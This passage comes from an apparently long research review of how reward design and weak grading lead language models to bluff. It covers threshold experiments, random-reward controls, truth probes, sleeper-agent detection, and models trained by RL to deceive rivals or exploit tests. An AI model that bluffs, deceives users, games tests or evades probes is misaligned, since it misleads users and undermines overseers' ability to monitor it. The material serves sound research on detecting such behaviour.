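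As the model becomes sure of the correct functions, W₀ shrinks, κ shrinks with it, and the simple threshold of 1 applies. A run between the two values should get worse and then recover. Qwen2.5-Coder labeled 66% of buggy functions as buggy before reinforcement learning. At pr/b = 1.25, this fell to 26% by step 10 and 0% by step 30, then recovered to 39% by the end of the run at step 100. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 65% to 7%, then recovered to 49% after 200 steps. An experimenter who stopped at step 30 would have reported a total collapse in both. The dip was much shallower on the Datalog puzzles. The runs closest above the threshold fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then ended at 94% to 98%.

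### Just below the threshold

The main Datalog model started with p = 0.77. With b = 0.6 and r = 0.737, the average reward is 0.60 for a bluff and 0.57 for an attempt, so pr/b is 0.95 and bluffs should replace attempts. But the checker rewards only valid lists, so training on that reward improves the lists and raises p. The ratio passes 1 when p reaches 0.6/0.737, or about 0.81. True verdicts can recover if the model reaches that point while it still makes attempts, but if attempts disappear first, the checker has no lists to reward and its reward can no longer improve them.

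All four runs at this ratio fell to lows between 6% and 48% true verdicts, then recovered, finishing at 68% to 85% after 160 steps. By then p was 0.86 to 0.87 and the ratio was 1.06 to 1.07.

A rise in p could also mean that the model had stopped attempting the hard puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this by having the starting model answer the puzzles that the model attempted late in training. The late model's answers were valid 89.8% of the time. The starting model's answers were valid 78.4% of the time on those puzzles and 77.3% on the whole set, so about 11 points of the rise came from better lists and about 1 from easier puzzles.

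### The random-pay control

To test whether checking caused the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov paired these runs with control runs that gave rewards at random. The starting model and the values of b and r were the same, but an UNDERIVABLE verdict on an underivable puzzle received r with probability 0.77, whatever list came with it. The average reward was therefore the same at the start, but the model could gain nothing by writing better lists. Regrading the answers afterwards confirmed that the control runs had rewarded valid and invalid lists at nearly the same rate (77.2% and 77.3%).

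They counted a run as surviving if at least 60% of its verdicts on underivable puzzles were true at the last evaluation, and as collapsed at 20% or less. There were nine matched pairs below the threshold:

| Puzzles and starting ratio | Pairs | With the checker | With random pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter proofs, 0.80 | 1 | 1 collapsed | 1 collapsed |
| Shorter proofs, 0.93 | 1 | 1 survived | 1 collapsed |
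| Shorter proofs, 0.95 | 4 | 4 survived | 4 collapsed |
| Longer proofs, 0.92 | 3 | 2 undecided, 1 collapsed | 3 collapsed |

Five of the nine checked runs survived, and none of the random-reward runs did. A difference this large would occur by chance with probability 0.015 (one-sided Fisher exact test). Four of the five survivors share a single ratio, so the result is strong evidence that checking can help a model slightly below the threshold survive. It is little evidence about models further below, and the one pair at 0.80 suggests that checking does not help those survive.

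Before the three pairs with longer proofs had finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a forecast from a simulation of this process. It gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and predicted that every random-reward run would collapse. Both predictions held, but true verdicts fell faster than the simulation had forecast.

Two rewards with the same starting average thus led the same model to opposite outcomes. Studies therefore need to report whether graders' initial approval of truthful answers depended on the answers being correct, as well as how often graders approved.

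### Seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov did runs on both sides of the predicted threshold in seven conditions. In two of them, extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists had first raised the Datalog model's p. For each side of the change in outcome, the table gives the ratio pr/b closest to the change at which all the checked runs ended the same way. In the mathematics task, collapse means falsely claiming not to know.

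| Task and model | p before training | All collapse at | All survive at | Runs at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2 and 4 |
| The same after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1 and 1 |
| Datalog, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1 and 2 |
| The same after extra training | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 | 0 and 3 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
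| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2 and 1 |

Bottman and Oblomkov predicted the threshold of 1 without fitting any constant, and no run above it ended in collapse. That is a success for such a simple formula. The ranges are loose, however. Both code ranges extend from 0.95 to 2 because the runs in between had not finished recovering, so a threshold of 1.5 would fit them just as well.

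At r/b = 1.39, the model for longer proofs survived in none of three runs before the extra training and in all three runs after it, with the same payoffs. The extra training raised the model's p from 0.66 to 0.77, but it also made the model more confident on the derivable puzzles. In a similar test with shorter proofs, a model that spent 100 steps at a ratio of 3 before a cut to 0.95 stayed at 89% or higher, with no dip. Although this was only one run, it gives experimenters reason to treat the starting checkpoint as part of the design, because the final reward alone does not determine where a model ends up.

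### The ceiling

Raising r should favour honest verdicts, and it did on buggy functions. But it also pushes the model towards answering BUGGY on correct functions, where that verdict is false. Bottman and Oblomkov used couplings measured before training to estimate that this push outweighs the pull from the correct functions at a ratio between about 2.15 and 2.2. Each figure below is the percentage of true verdicts at a run's last evaluation.

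| pr/b | Qwen2.5-Coder, buggy functions | Qwen2.5-Coder, correct functions | Phi-3.5-mini, buggy functions | Phi-3.5-mini, correct functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2.00 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3.00 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

The test set has equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, so the average of the two figures is the model's accuracy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, accuracy is 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Someone who scored only the buggy functions would have picked the model trained at a ratio of 3 as the most honest.

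### Spillover that can pass for a change of character

Both the dip and the ceiling depend on the coupling. To measure it, Bottman and Oblomkov computed the gradient of the log-odds of the two verdicts directly after the prompt. This gradient is the direction in parameter space that would shift those odds fastest. They then compared the two classes' average gradients, giving more weight to items on which the model was undecided. A coupling of 0 means that the model can change its verdict on one class without affecting the other, and a coupling of 1 means that an update moves both equally.

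The coupling was 1.03 (standard error 0.07) on the main Datalog model and between 0.89 and 0.99 on the other three models measured. Early in training, an update on derivable puzzles should therefore move the model's verdict on underivable puzzles about as much as an update on underivable puzzles would.

These figures come from gradients computed before reinforcement learning, so they predict spillover rather than measure it. The clearest observed case is a run that trained Qwen2.5-Coder only on buggy functions, at a ratio of 1.25. The early dip vanished, as the formula predicts when κ is zero, and the model called 92% of buggy functions buggy by step 10. But its accuracy on correct functions, which it did not see in that phase of training, fell from 80% to 42% at step 10, 2% at step 20 and 0% at step 30.

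A shared tendency to say BUGGY explains the model's false answers about correct functions more simply than a change of persona does, and this tendency had been predicted from the gradients. An experimenter who tested only correct functions could easily conclude that the model had taken on a dishonest character, because its answers went from mostly true to entirely false on a kind of question absent from the training. Persona selection predicts this sort of breadth when the rewarded answers suggest a dishonest speaker. But this run mainly reinforced true verdicts with working counterexamples, which are what a careful reviewer would write. The persona account could still fit the result if the persona were a reviewer who finds fault with everything.

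The collapsed runs could also be mistaken for evidence of the drift account, which predicts that the share of true answers will move in opposite directions on uncheckable and checkable questions. At a ratio of 0.95, true verdicts by Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 66% to 0% on buggy functions and rose from 80% to 100% on correct ones. The rise required no better knowledge or checking, because the model output CORRECT for every function, and half of the functions were correct.

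An experimenter can guard against both mistakes by making each answer word true equally often in every class. In a proposed version of the code task, half of the prompts would ask whether the function is correct and half whether it has a bug, with "yes" or "no" as the answer. A model with a learned bias towards one word would then favour that word whether or not it was true, while a change in the model's truthfulness would produce more or fewer true answers to both kinds of prompt. The lake questions need a similar control, because a model could learn to tell every angler "yes". Some of the anglers should hope for the fish that the lake really has, and others should hope that it has no pike. It would also help to measure the coupling between the training questions and the planned test questions in advance, and to include some test questions with a coupling near zero, because spillover to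 those would be harder to attribute to a shared verdict.

### How far the results reach

The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps. Every code run used a single seed, and most endpoints of the ranges in the seven conditions also come from a single seed. The work is a preprint, and its code and data have not yet been released.

The restriction to two verdicts probably matters most for preference training. Because the model begins with a one-word verdict, a bluff is easy to define and a shared bias is easy to learn. An ordinary answer contains several claims and can hedge each to a different degree. There is no reason to expect a coupling near 1 between claims such as a boiling point and the reference that supports it, so a study of ordinary answers would have to measure the coupling again.

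### Replacing the program with fallible graders

In the derivation, b is the average reward for bluffs and pr is the average reward for other answers. If u is the share of bluffs among a model's answers to a question, the covariance between bluffing and reward is u(1 − u)(b − pr), which is positive exactly when the rewards favour bluffing. An experimenter can estimate this covariance for any human or AI grader by sampling answers before training, labelling the bluffs and having the grader score every answer.

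In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding rule for a grader that only accepts or rejects answers. The direction of learning under GRPO depends on the sign of J, the rate at which the grader accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupted the rewards at controlled rates. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their analysis also predicts that noise slows learning but doesn't change the end result as long as J stays above zero.

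Suppose graders catch 40% of bluffs and approve the other 60%, but approve only 55% of honest answers because these admit doubt. J is then 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, so training should favour bluffs. If graders caught half of the bluffs, J would be +0.05 and training should favour honest answers.

J can be high on average but negative on the questions that graders cannot check, and training will reward bluffs on those questions if the model can distinguish them from the rest. Rad and colleagues treat grading errors as random, with a fixed rate, but graders tend to miss the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly. *Checking the Checkers* points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

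The random-pay control could also be used here. In a proposed version, people grade a sample of answers about facts the experimenter controls. One copy of the model trains on their real grades. For a second copy, the experimenter shuffles the grades of the honest answers among themselves, which keeps their average but removes any connection with quality. If only the first copy keeps giving honest answers, the cause is the graders' knowledge rather than their general liking for honest answers. Because the model keeps writing new answers during training, the experimenter would need either fresh grades or a reward model fitted to each set of grades.

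Retraining a reward model can change much more than the intended preference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, controlled for this with a placebo. They retrained copies of a reward model to reward features such as headers and lists more or less. The placebo copy was trained on the same text, with labels that reproduced the original model's preferences. Before any of their 54 training runs, they used each feature's covariance with the change in reward, the same quantity as in the bluff comparison, to forecast how much that feature would change. The forecast got the direction right in all 20 cases where it was consistent across starting models, and explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps.

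Those features concerned format and length, and nobody has yet shown that the forecast works for false claims. The forecast also held for less time for quality than for style. Wang and colleagues ranked their edits by how far they expected the reward to outpace stronger judges' scores. The ranking was nearly perfect over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but had reversed by step 200 for the controlled edits. The early dip on the code task also shows that the first steps can move in a different direction from the run as a whole. An experimenter who uses the covariance to predict bluffing should recompute it at several checkpoints, using new answers from the model and new scores from the graders.

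## Probing the model before and after training

The rewards can help predict when a model will start to bluff, but they do not show whether it still represents the bluff as false. A neutral question gives only partial evidence of that. A probe uses the model's activations (the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token) rather than its reply. But a probe can pick up differences between true and false statements that have nothing to do with truth, so the result depends heavily on which statements and controls the experimenter chooses.

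### Fitting a probe at each checkpoint

In this proposed procedure, the experimenter writes two statements about each of the 256 lakes whose fish the model knew before preference training. The statements are identical except that one names the right fish and the other a wrong one. Each of the eight species appears equally often in true and false statements. Neither the lake's name nor the fish's name alone then indicates whether a statement is true, so a probe can succeed only if the activations reflect whether the lake and fish match.

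The model processes every statement, and the experimenter records the activations at the last token. Half of the lakes are for fitting the probe and half for testing it, with both statements about a lake in the same half. The simplest probe uses the difference of means. If h(s) is the list of activations for statement s at the chosen layer, then

t = average of h(s) over true statements − average of h(s) over false statements.

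The score of a new statement is t · h(s), calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A higher score means the statement more closely resembles the true ones. Classifying statements also requires a cutoff, such as the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. Logistic regression, a common alternative, fits the direction and the cutoff together.

The frozen probe keeps its direction and cutoff from the SFT checkpoint. Some fitting procedures first subtract each checkpoint's average activations, which shifts the cutoff as the model changes, so the probe is no longer fully frozen. The refit probe should use the same statements and the same layer at every checkpoint, because choosing the best layer each time would give it extra chances to succeed by luck.

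The demonstration-only arm needs the same probes, because any further training can shift activations. A probe used as evidence must not be part of the reward, because training could then change its score directly. However, Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Fel and colleagues (2026) in which a probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score but passed no gradient through it.

### Ranking and the old cutoff

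AUROC measures how well a probe ranks statements. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Accuracy at the original cutoff is a stricter test, because each score must also stay on the correct side of that cutoff.

Suppose four true statements score 2, 3, 4 and 5, four false ones score −5, −4, −3 and −2, and the cutoff is 0. The AUROC is 1 and the accuracy is 100%. If training raises every score by 6, the true statements still score higher than the false ones, so the AUROC is still 1. But all eight scores are now above 0, so the old cutoff classifies every statement as true and accuracy falls to 50%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might think the distinction had disappeared. The AUROC shows that it remains, but doesn't reveal the shift in scores.

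| Frozen probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, accuracy at old cutoff | Refit probe, held-out statements | Strict form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Supported | Supported |
| High | Low | High | Counts against it, because the scores have shifted | Supported |
| Near 0.5 | Near 50% | High | Counts against it, because the encoding has changed | Supported |
| Well below 0.5 | Below 50% | High | Counts against it, unless the frozen probe was tracking the model's answer | Supported |
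| Near 0.5 | Near 50% | Near chance | Counts against it | Counts against it, if refitting still works on facts that training should not have affected |
| High | High or low | Near chance | Unclear | The refit has probably failed, for example from too few statements |

"High" and "low" are relative to the SFT checkpoint and the demonstration-only arm. If the old cutoff fails equally badly in both arms, training on answer comparisons did not cause the shift.

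A high AUROC can also hide a rotation. Suppose that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whichever direction the probe uses, and that the group averages are D apart. If training turns the true–false direction by an angle θ, the frozen probe detects a separation of only D·cos θ, and

AUROC = Φ(D·cos θ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an invented separation of D = 4σ, AUROC is 0.998 before any rotation, 0.95 after 55 degrees and 0.69 after 80 degrees. A turn of 55 degrees, roughly what Sturgeon and colleagues measured in their emergently misaligned model, could therefore leave the frozen probe looking healthy.

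Experimenters should report the angle between the frozen and refit directions as well. The angle between two probes fitted to different halves of the statements at the same checkpoint provides a baseline, since sampling noise alone makes their directions differ. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Nabi (2026) found that reinforcement learning with GRPO also rotated a probe's direction, while a refit probe stayed as accurate as before.

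### Simple statements across a whole training pipeline

The true–false direction seems to survive ordinary post-training, at least for simple statements. Du and colleagues compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's Instruct version and an SFT model from the Tülu 3 project. Each prompt showed two true and two false statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by another statement for the model to label. A typical statement said which country a city was in. Du and colleagues built each probe from the difference of means at the last token of the prompt, fitting it on five of six sets of statements and testing it on the remaining set, which covered a new subject.

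They also used the directions to steer the models, adding t to the activations to push the label from FALSE to TRUE, or subtracting it for the reverse. They measured the effect as a share of the largest possible change in the gap between the two labels' probabilities. The table gives the results for the Instruct model.

| Test statements | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering, own direction | Steering, base model's direction |
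|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe was never more than 2.3 points worse than the Instruct model's own probe, and it was better on three of the six sets. This stability is more informative because the difference of means did detect a change when Du and colleagues used it to find a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%.

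Another test by Du and colleagues found some change in how the models represent facts. They copied activations for a true statement into a model that was processing a false one, to see whether the label would flip. Activations from the base model almost always flipped the label in the post-trained models, but copying in the other direction often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the base model's representations of knowledge usable and develops new ones. So even when a probe transfers well, the model's representations of facts may still have changed.

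We can learn little about preference training in particular from these results. Preference training was only one part of the Instruct model's training pipeline. The SFT model was trained on another organisation's data, so subtracting its results from the Instruct model's would not isolate the effect of the preference stage. The statements also put no pressure on the models to answer falsely, so the tests would not detect a change that appears only when a user hopes for a particular answer.

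A closer comparison would use the released SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3, which come from the same pipeline. The experimenter could present each statement in a neutral prompt and again in a message from someone who wants it to be true. If a frozen probe worked on the neutral prompts but failed on the other messages, a test with only neutral prompts would have missed the change that matters.

### Collapsed models on the logic puzzles

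Bottman and Oblomkov also probed the models that, after training, labeled nearly every underivable logic puzzle derivable. They fitted a logistic-regression probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the verdict. They used 800 puzzles, 70% of them for fitting, and chose the layer using the starting model, on which the probe was 99% accurate. They then applied the probe unchanged to the trained models.

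Ten runs that began from the main Datalog model collapsed, four with the checker and six with random rewards. The table shows three of these runs and three others. The ratio is again pr/b.

| Reward and ratio | True verdicts on underivable puzzles | Frozen probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, accuracy at old cutoff | Refit probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, 0.40 | 0% | 0.916 | 50.8% | 97.5% |
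| Checker, 0.80 | 0% | 0.976 | 64.2% | 97.5% |
| Random pay, 0.95 | 1% | 0.987 | 72.5% | 97.9% |
| Checker, 0.93 | 35% | 0.999 | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| Checker, 0.95, after a fall and recovery | 85% | 0.999 | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Checker, 3.00 | 100% | 1.000 | 99.2% | 99.6% |

Across all ten collapsed runs, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99, but its old cutoff classified 55% to 98% of underivable puzzles as derivable. On this probe, a positive score means "derivable". Underivable puzzles averaged between +2 and +13 in the collapsed runs, compared with between −18 and −9 in runs that stayed honest or recovered. Derivable puzzles still averaged much higher, between +22 and +27, so the probe could still separate the two groups even though most scores were now positive.

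This result matches the second row of the table of possible results. It supports the weak form of output-only change, because the collapsed models still separated the two kinds of puzzle. It counts against the strict form, because the activations moved far enough to break a probe that had been 99% accurate. If training had changed only a later step that puts this distinction into words, the old cutoff should still have worked.

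A defender of the strict form could reply that the probed layer already contains part of that later step. Bottman and Oblomkov report accuracy at the old cutoff only for layer 27, the one they chose. The distinction was clearer two layers earlier, where the AUROC in the collapsed runs was 0.99 to 1.00. If the old cutoff still worked at some earlier layer, training could have left the distinction intact up to that layer and altered the path from it to the verdict. Testing the frozen probe's accuracy at every layer would settle this for these models.

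The result also held on puzzles with longer proofs, though less strongly. The starting model's probe was only about 90% accurate there, and its AUROC in the six collapsed runs ranged from 0.895 to 0.953.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

The probe's scores in the puzzle experiment changed with the model's verdicts, so the probe may have been tracking the answer the model was about to give instead of the truth. The starting model answered almost every puzzle correctly, so the labels "this puzzle is derivable" and "the model is about to answer DERIVABLE" almost always matched in the data used to fit the probe. Fitting a probe to such data can't show which of the two it has learned.

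*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolated this problem in a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. In the main version, the prompt also assigns a letter to each value, and the model replies with a letter. The letters change on every trial, so no letter always stands for the same value.

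On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. A probe fitted on these trials with "truth" labels is identical to one fitted with "prescribed answer" labels. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so for a probe fitted only on allies,

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

A truth score far below 0.5 may therefore mean that the probe is tracking the prescribed answer, so such a score does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu compared probes fitted only on ally trials with probes fitted on both ally and rival trials. All the probes were fitted with "truth" labels and tested on held-out rival trials. The scores below are from the models' last layers.

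| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC, fitted on allies only | Truth AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The rewarded models were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded false answers to rivals, while the instructed model was only given directions in its prompt. Mistral-7B learned to give every rival the same value, which was false in about half of the trials, so its overall results look like those of a model that deceives rivals about half of the time. Experimenters should split the results by the true value to check for this pattern before treating any model as a partial deceiver.

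Jayabahu points out that the second kind of probe had labelled rival trials and about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for the first. The improvement therefore cannot be credited entirely to separating the two labels. The prompt also contained the true value, so the probe may have found a retained copy of it.

The same ambiguity affects the work of Du and colleagues. A model that labels a true statement correctly is about to write TRUE, so their direction could partly represent the next word. Assigning random letters to "true" and "false" in each prompt, as in Jayabahu's game, would separate truth from the next word. The ambiguity is smaller for the collapsed puzzle models, since the probe could still separate the two kinds of puzzle when the model gave both the same verdict. But a model might give UNDERIVABLE a probability of 3% on underivable puzzles and 0.1% on derivable ones, and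 still choose DERIVABLE every time. An experimenter could check this by computing an AUROC from the verdict probabilities. If this AUROC matched the probe's, the distinction would have reached the output, but too weakly to change the answer.

To avoid perfect aliasing for the lakes, the experimenter has to fit the probe partly on messages in which the model gives a false answer. The experimenter can label such messages, but a company that wants to monitor a model it has not yet caught giving false answers may have none.

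### When frozen and refit probes disagree

Refitting a probe can make an unchanged model appear to have changed. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its parameters, then fitted a probe on ally trials under one wording and kept it frozen for the other fourteen. On rival trials, probes refit for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe never scored below 0.875. In the most extreme case, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

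But the frozen probe is not always better. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the value from two quantities and a rule. A probe frozen from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while refit probes reached 1.000. Experimenters therefore need both frozen and refit probes, along with test cases in which the possible labels differ, because good results on honest answers cannot show which probe to trust when the model answers falsely.

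Frequent checkpoints also help. In three further training runs with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu's last-layer probe still ranked rival trials perfectly when the model was giving rivals false answers more than 90% of the time. Its AUROC then fell from 1 to nearly 0 within a few checkpoints. A separate measure of how well middle layers encoded the value stayed between 0.86 and 1.00 throughout. Someone who probed only the last layer at the start and end would see the reversal but miss that it came late and that the middle layers still encoded the value.

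### A probe that failed on an RLHF model

Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. The method takes a question about whether the model is a helpful AI, subtracts the activations for the answer "yes" from those for "no", and uses the difference to detect bad behaviour. On the sleeper agent, it distinguished flawed programs from sound ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and searched over layers and training settings, but their best result on their own RLHF model was still close to chance.

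They conclude that misleading behaviour that arises unintentionally may differ from misleading behaviour that researchers build in. The result is good evidence that a probe's success on a sleeper agent does not guarantee success on other models. But it does not show that RLHF destroyed an internal distinction between right and wrong answers, because the model may never have represented its programs as wrong. A model with 7 billion parameters can fail a hard programming problem because it lacks the ability to solve it, in which case there is no hidden knowledge for a probe to find.

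The sleeper agent is an easier target because it writes flawed programs when the trigger is present, so a probe could succeed by detecting the trigger. Examples drawn from a question about being a helpful AI may also be poorly suited to finding programming errors. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which general deception probes fell to an average AUROC of 0.376 on new domains after reinforcement learning. Bottman and Oblomkov add that a probe refit on the task's own domain in that study could still separate honest code from code that exploited the tests.

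In a proposed follow-up, the experimenter would have the SFT checkpoint attempt each problem 20 times and keep the problems it solved at least 16 times, to select ones the model could already solve reliably. If the RLHF model failed some of these, the experimenter could show it the failed program beside a working one of similar length and ask which was correct. The experimenter would also fit a probe on correct and incorrect programs at both checkpoints and test it on new problems. If the probe worked before RLHF but failed afterwards, that would count against the weak form. If it failed at both checkpoints, the model probably never represented these errors as errors, and the result couldn't show whether RLHF had changed only the model's output.

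### Checking what the probe has learned

A probe can also succeed by learning the topic. If all the false statements named char and the true ones named other fish, the probe could simply detect char. Balancing the species across true and false statements prevents this. The 160 untaught lakes are a further check, because a probe for truth should be at chance on statements about them. The same probe should also be at chance on the taught lakes when applied to a checkpoint from before training on the documents.

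Even with balanced species, the probe might detect only that a lake and a fish appeared together in the documents, not whether a statement about them is true. Negated statements distinguish these cases. "The main sport fish in this lake is not char" is true when the documents name another species, so a probe that detects only the association will rank false negated statements above true ones. The experimenter should include both affirmative and negated statements in the fitting and test data and report their scores separately.

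Jayabahu reversed the rule in some prompts in the version of the game where the model had to work out the value. One prompt gave two queue lengths and set the value to 1 if the first was shorter, while others did the opposite, so neither the order of the numbers nor the rule alone was enough to find the value. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both allies and rivals stayed at chance up to layer 16, then reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the value outright, the probe could detect it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the later layers contained the result of the comparison rather than a copy of a word in the prompt. But this model gave allies the true value only about three quarters of the time, so the test did not reproduce the reliable deception of the main experiment.

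Refitting the probe with shuffled labels can reveal leaks between the fitting and test data. The experimenter tosses a coin for each lake to decide which of its two statements to label "true", then refits the probe. The probe's AUROC on new lakes should be close to 0.5, and repeating the procedure a hundred times shows how much it varies by chance. If the scores are consistently high, the two sets probably share some material, such as two paraphrases of one statement. A high AUROC on the fitting data means little, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit a few hundred statements whatever their labels.

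Overlap between fitting and test examples can make a large difference to a probe's score. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, a probe detected whether the prompt contained an instruction to deceive, with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when both sets of examples came from the same episodes of the game. With new episodes and new wordings, it scored 0.66 to 0.95. The second test also left fewer examples for fitting, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

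A probe could pass all these checks even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. Steering can test whether the model uses it, but the direction that best predicts the truth may have little effect on behaviour. In the Gemma model rewarded for deceiving rivals, adding the direction from the probe that scored 1.000 made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, steering with that direction varied the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on trials where the true value was 1. Steering with the direction from the ally-only probe varied it between 16% and 93%, although that probe was far worse at detecting the truth on rival trials.

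Even a large effect can be misleading, because adding the same direction on every trial may simply push the model towards answering "1". This would make its answers more truthful when the value is 1 and less truthful when it is 0. The steering experiments of Du and colleagues have a similar weakness, since steering can make a model write TRUE more often without changing what it represents as true.

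A better test for the lakes would change only the truth signal. While the model processes one statement about a lake, the experimenter replaces the component of its activations along t with that from the matched statement, which names the other fish. The model then answers a question that depends on the fish, such as which bait to bring. If the answer changes to suit the other fish, and the same swap along random directions does not change it that way, the model probably uses that part of its activations. If nothing changes, the model might be using another copy of the information, so the experimenter should repeat the swap at several layers before concluding that the probe found a signal the model doesn't use.

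## Changing what a training answer implies about the speaker

Probes can help locate a change inside a model, but they cannot show whether weak checking or a change of character caused it. If persona selection is correct, training on the same false answer should affect the model's later behaviour differently when the prompt changes what that answer implies about the speaker. An experimenter can test this causal prediction on behaviour alone. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying, which teaches bullying, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

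### The same answers in different contexts

This proposed design uses invented numbers. It has 2,000 pairs of answers to anglers about lakes whose main fish the SFT checkpoint can name correctly. In each pair, the chosen answer says the lake is good for char, and the rejected answer correctly names another fish. Four copies of the checkpoint are trained on these pairs, and their training data differs only in a note placed before the angler's message.

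| Arm | Note in the training prompt | What the false answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | The speaker misleads someone who relies on the reply |
| Irrelevant | The angler keeps his reading glasses in a blue case | The same |
| Fiction | The reply will be a line for a boastful guide in a short story | The speaker can write a part |
| Advocacy | The angler is practising for a debate and wants the case for char, right or wrong | The speaker can argue an assigned side |

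After training, the experimenter asks all four copies sincere questions about other lakes, without a note. The experimenter also asks neutral questions about the same lakes, to check that the copies still have the right information about the fish.

Suppose a careful character would give the false answer to a sincere angler with probability 0.02, and a flatterer with probability 0.5. By the formula for persona selection given earlier, one such answer lowers the odds in favour of the careful character from 9:1 to 0.36:1. If the angler asks for fiction, both characters are likely to give the answer, say with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, so the odds fall only to 8.5:1. Persona selection therefore predicts many more false claims in the plain arm than in the fiction arm, while drift predicts little difference.

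### Why fixed pairs and DPO suit the test

In reinforcement learning, the note would also change which answers the model writes. Suppose the checkpoint falsely confirms the char in 10% of its replies to sincere messages and 95% of its replies to requests for fiction. With GRPO and groups of eight, about 66% of the fiction groups would contain only false answers, and about 43% of the sincere groups would contain only true ones. If the reward depends only on whether the reply confirms the char, all the answers in such a group earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that group. The arms would then differ in how much the model learned from them as well as in what the answers implied.

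Recontextualization is one way to reduce this problem. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes it as generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and training on them under prompts that permit it. An experimenter could similarly generate all the answers under one prompt and attach the notes afterwards. DPO is simpler because the answers already exist.

DPO also keeps the initial strength of training more equal across pairs. In the standard loss, as given in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), the model in training and the reference model receive the same prompt. The two models are identical at the start, so every pair begins with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, however likely the note makes the false answer. If each answer were a single token, the first update would also apply the same push to the scores that the model converts into token probabilities, raising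 one answer's score and lowering the other's equally. The push is less uniform for longer answers.

Supervised fine-tuning lacks this property. It raises a token's score in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability, so a note that increases the probability of a false answer from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the update nine times smaller. The fiction arm might then show less spillover simply because it had learned less. The same problem would return in DPO if the experimenter left the note out of the reference model's prompt, because the model being trained would already favor the false answer more than the reference model does, which would shrink the update.

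### Evidence that the request matters

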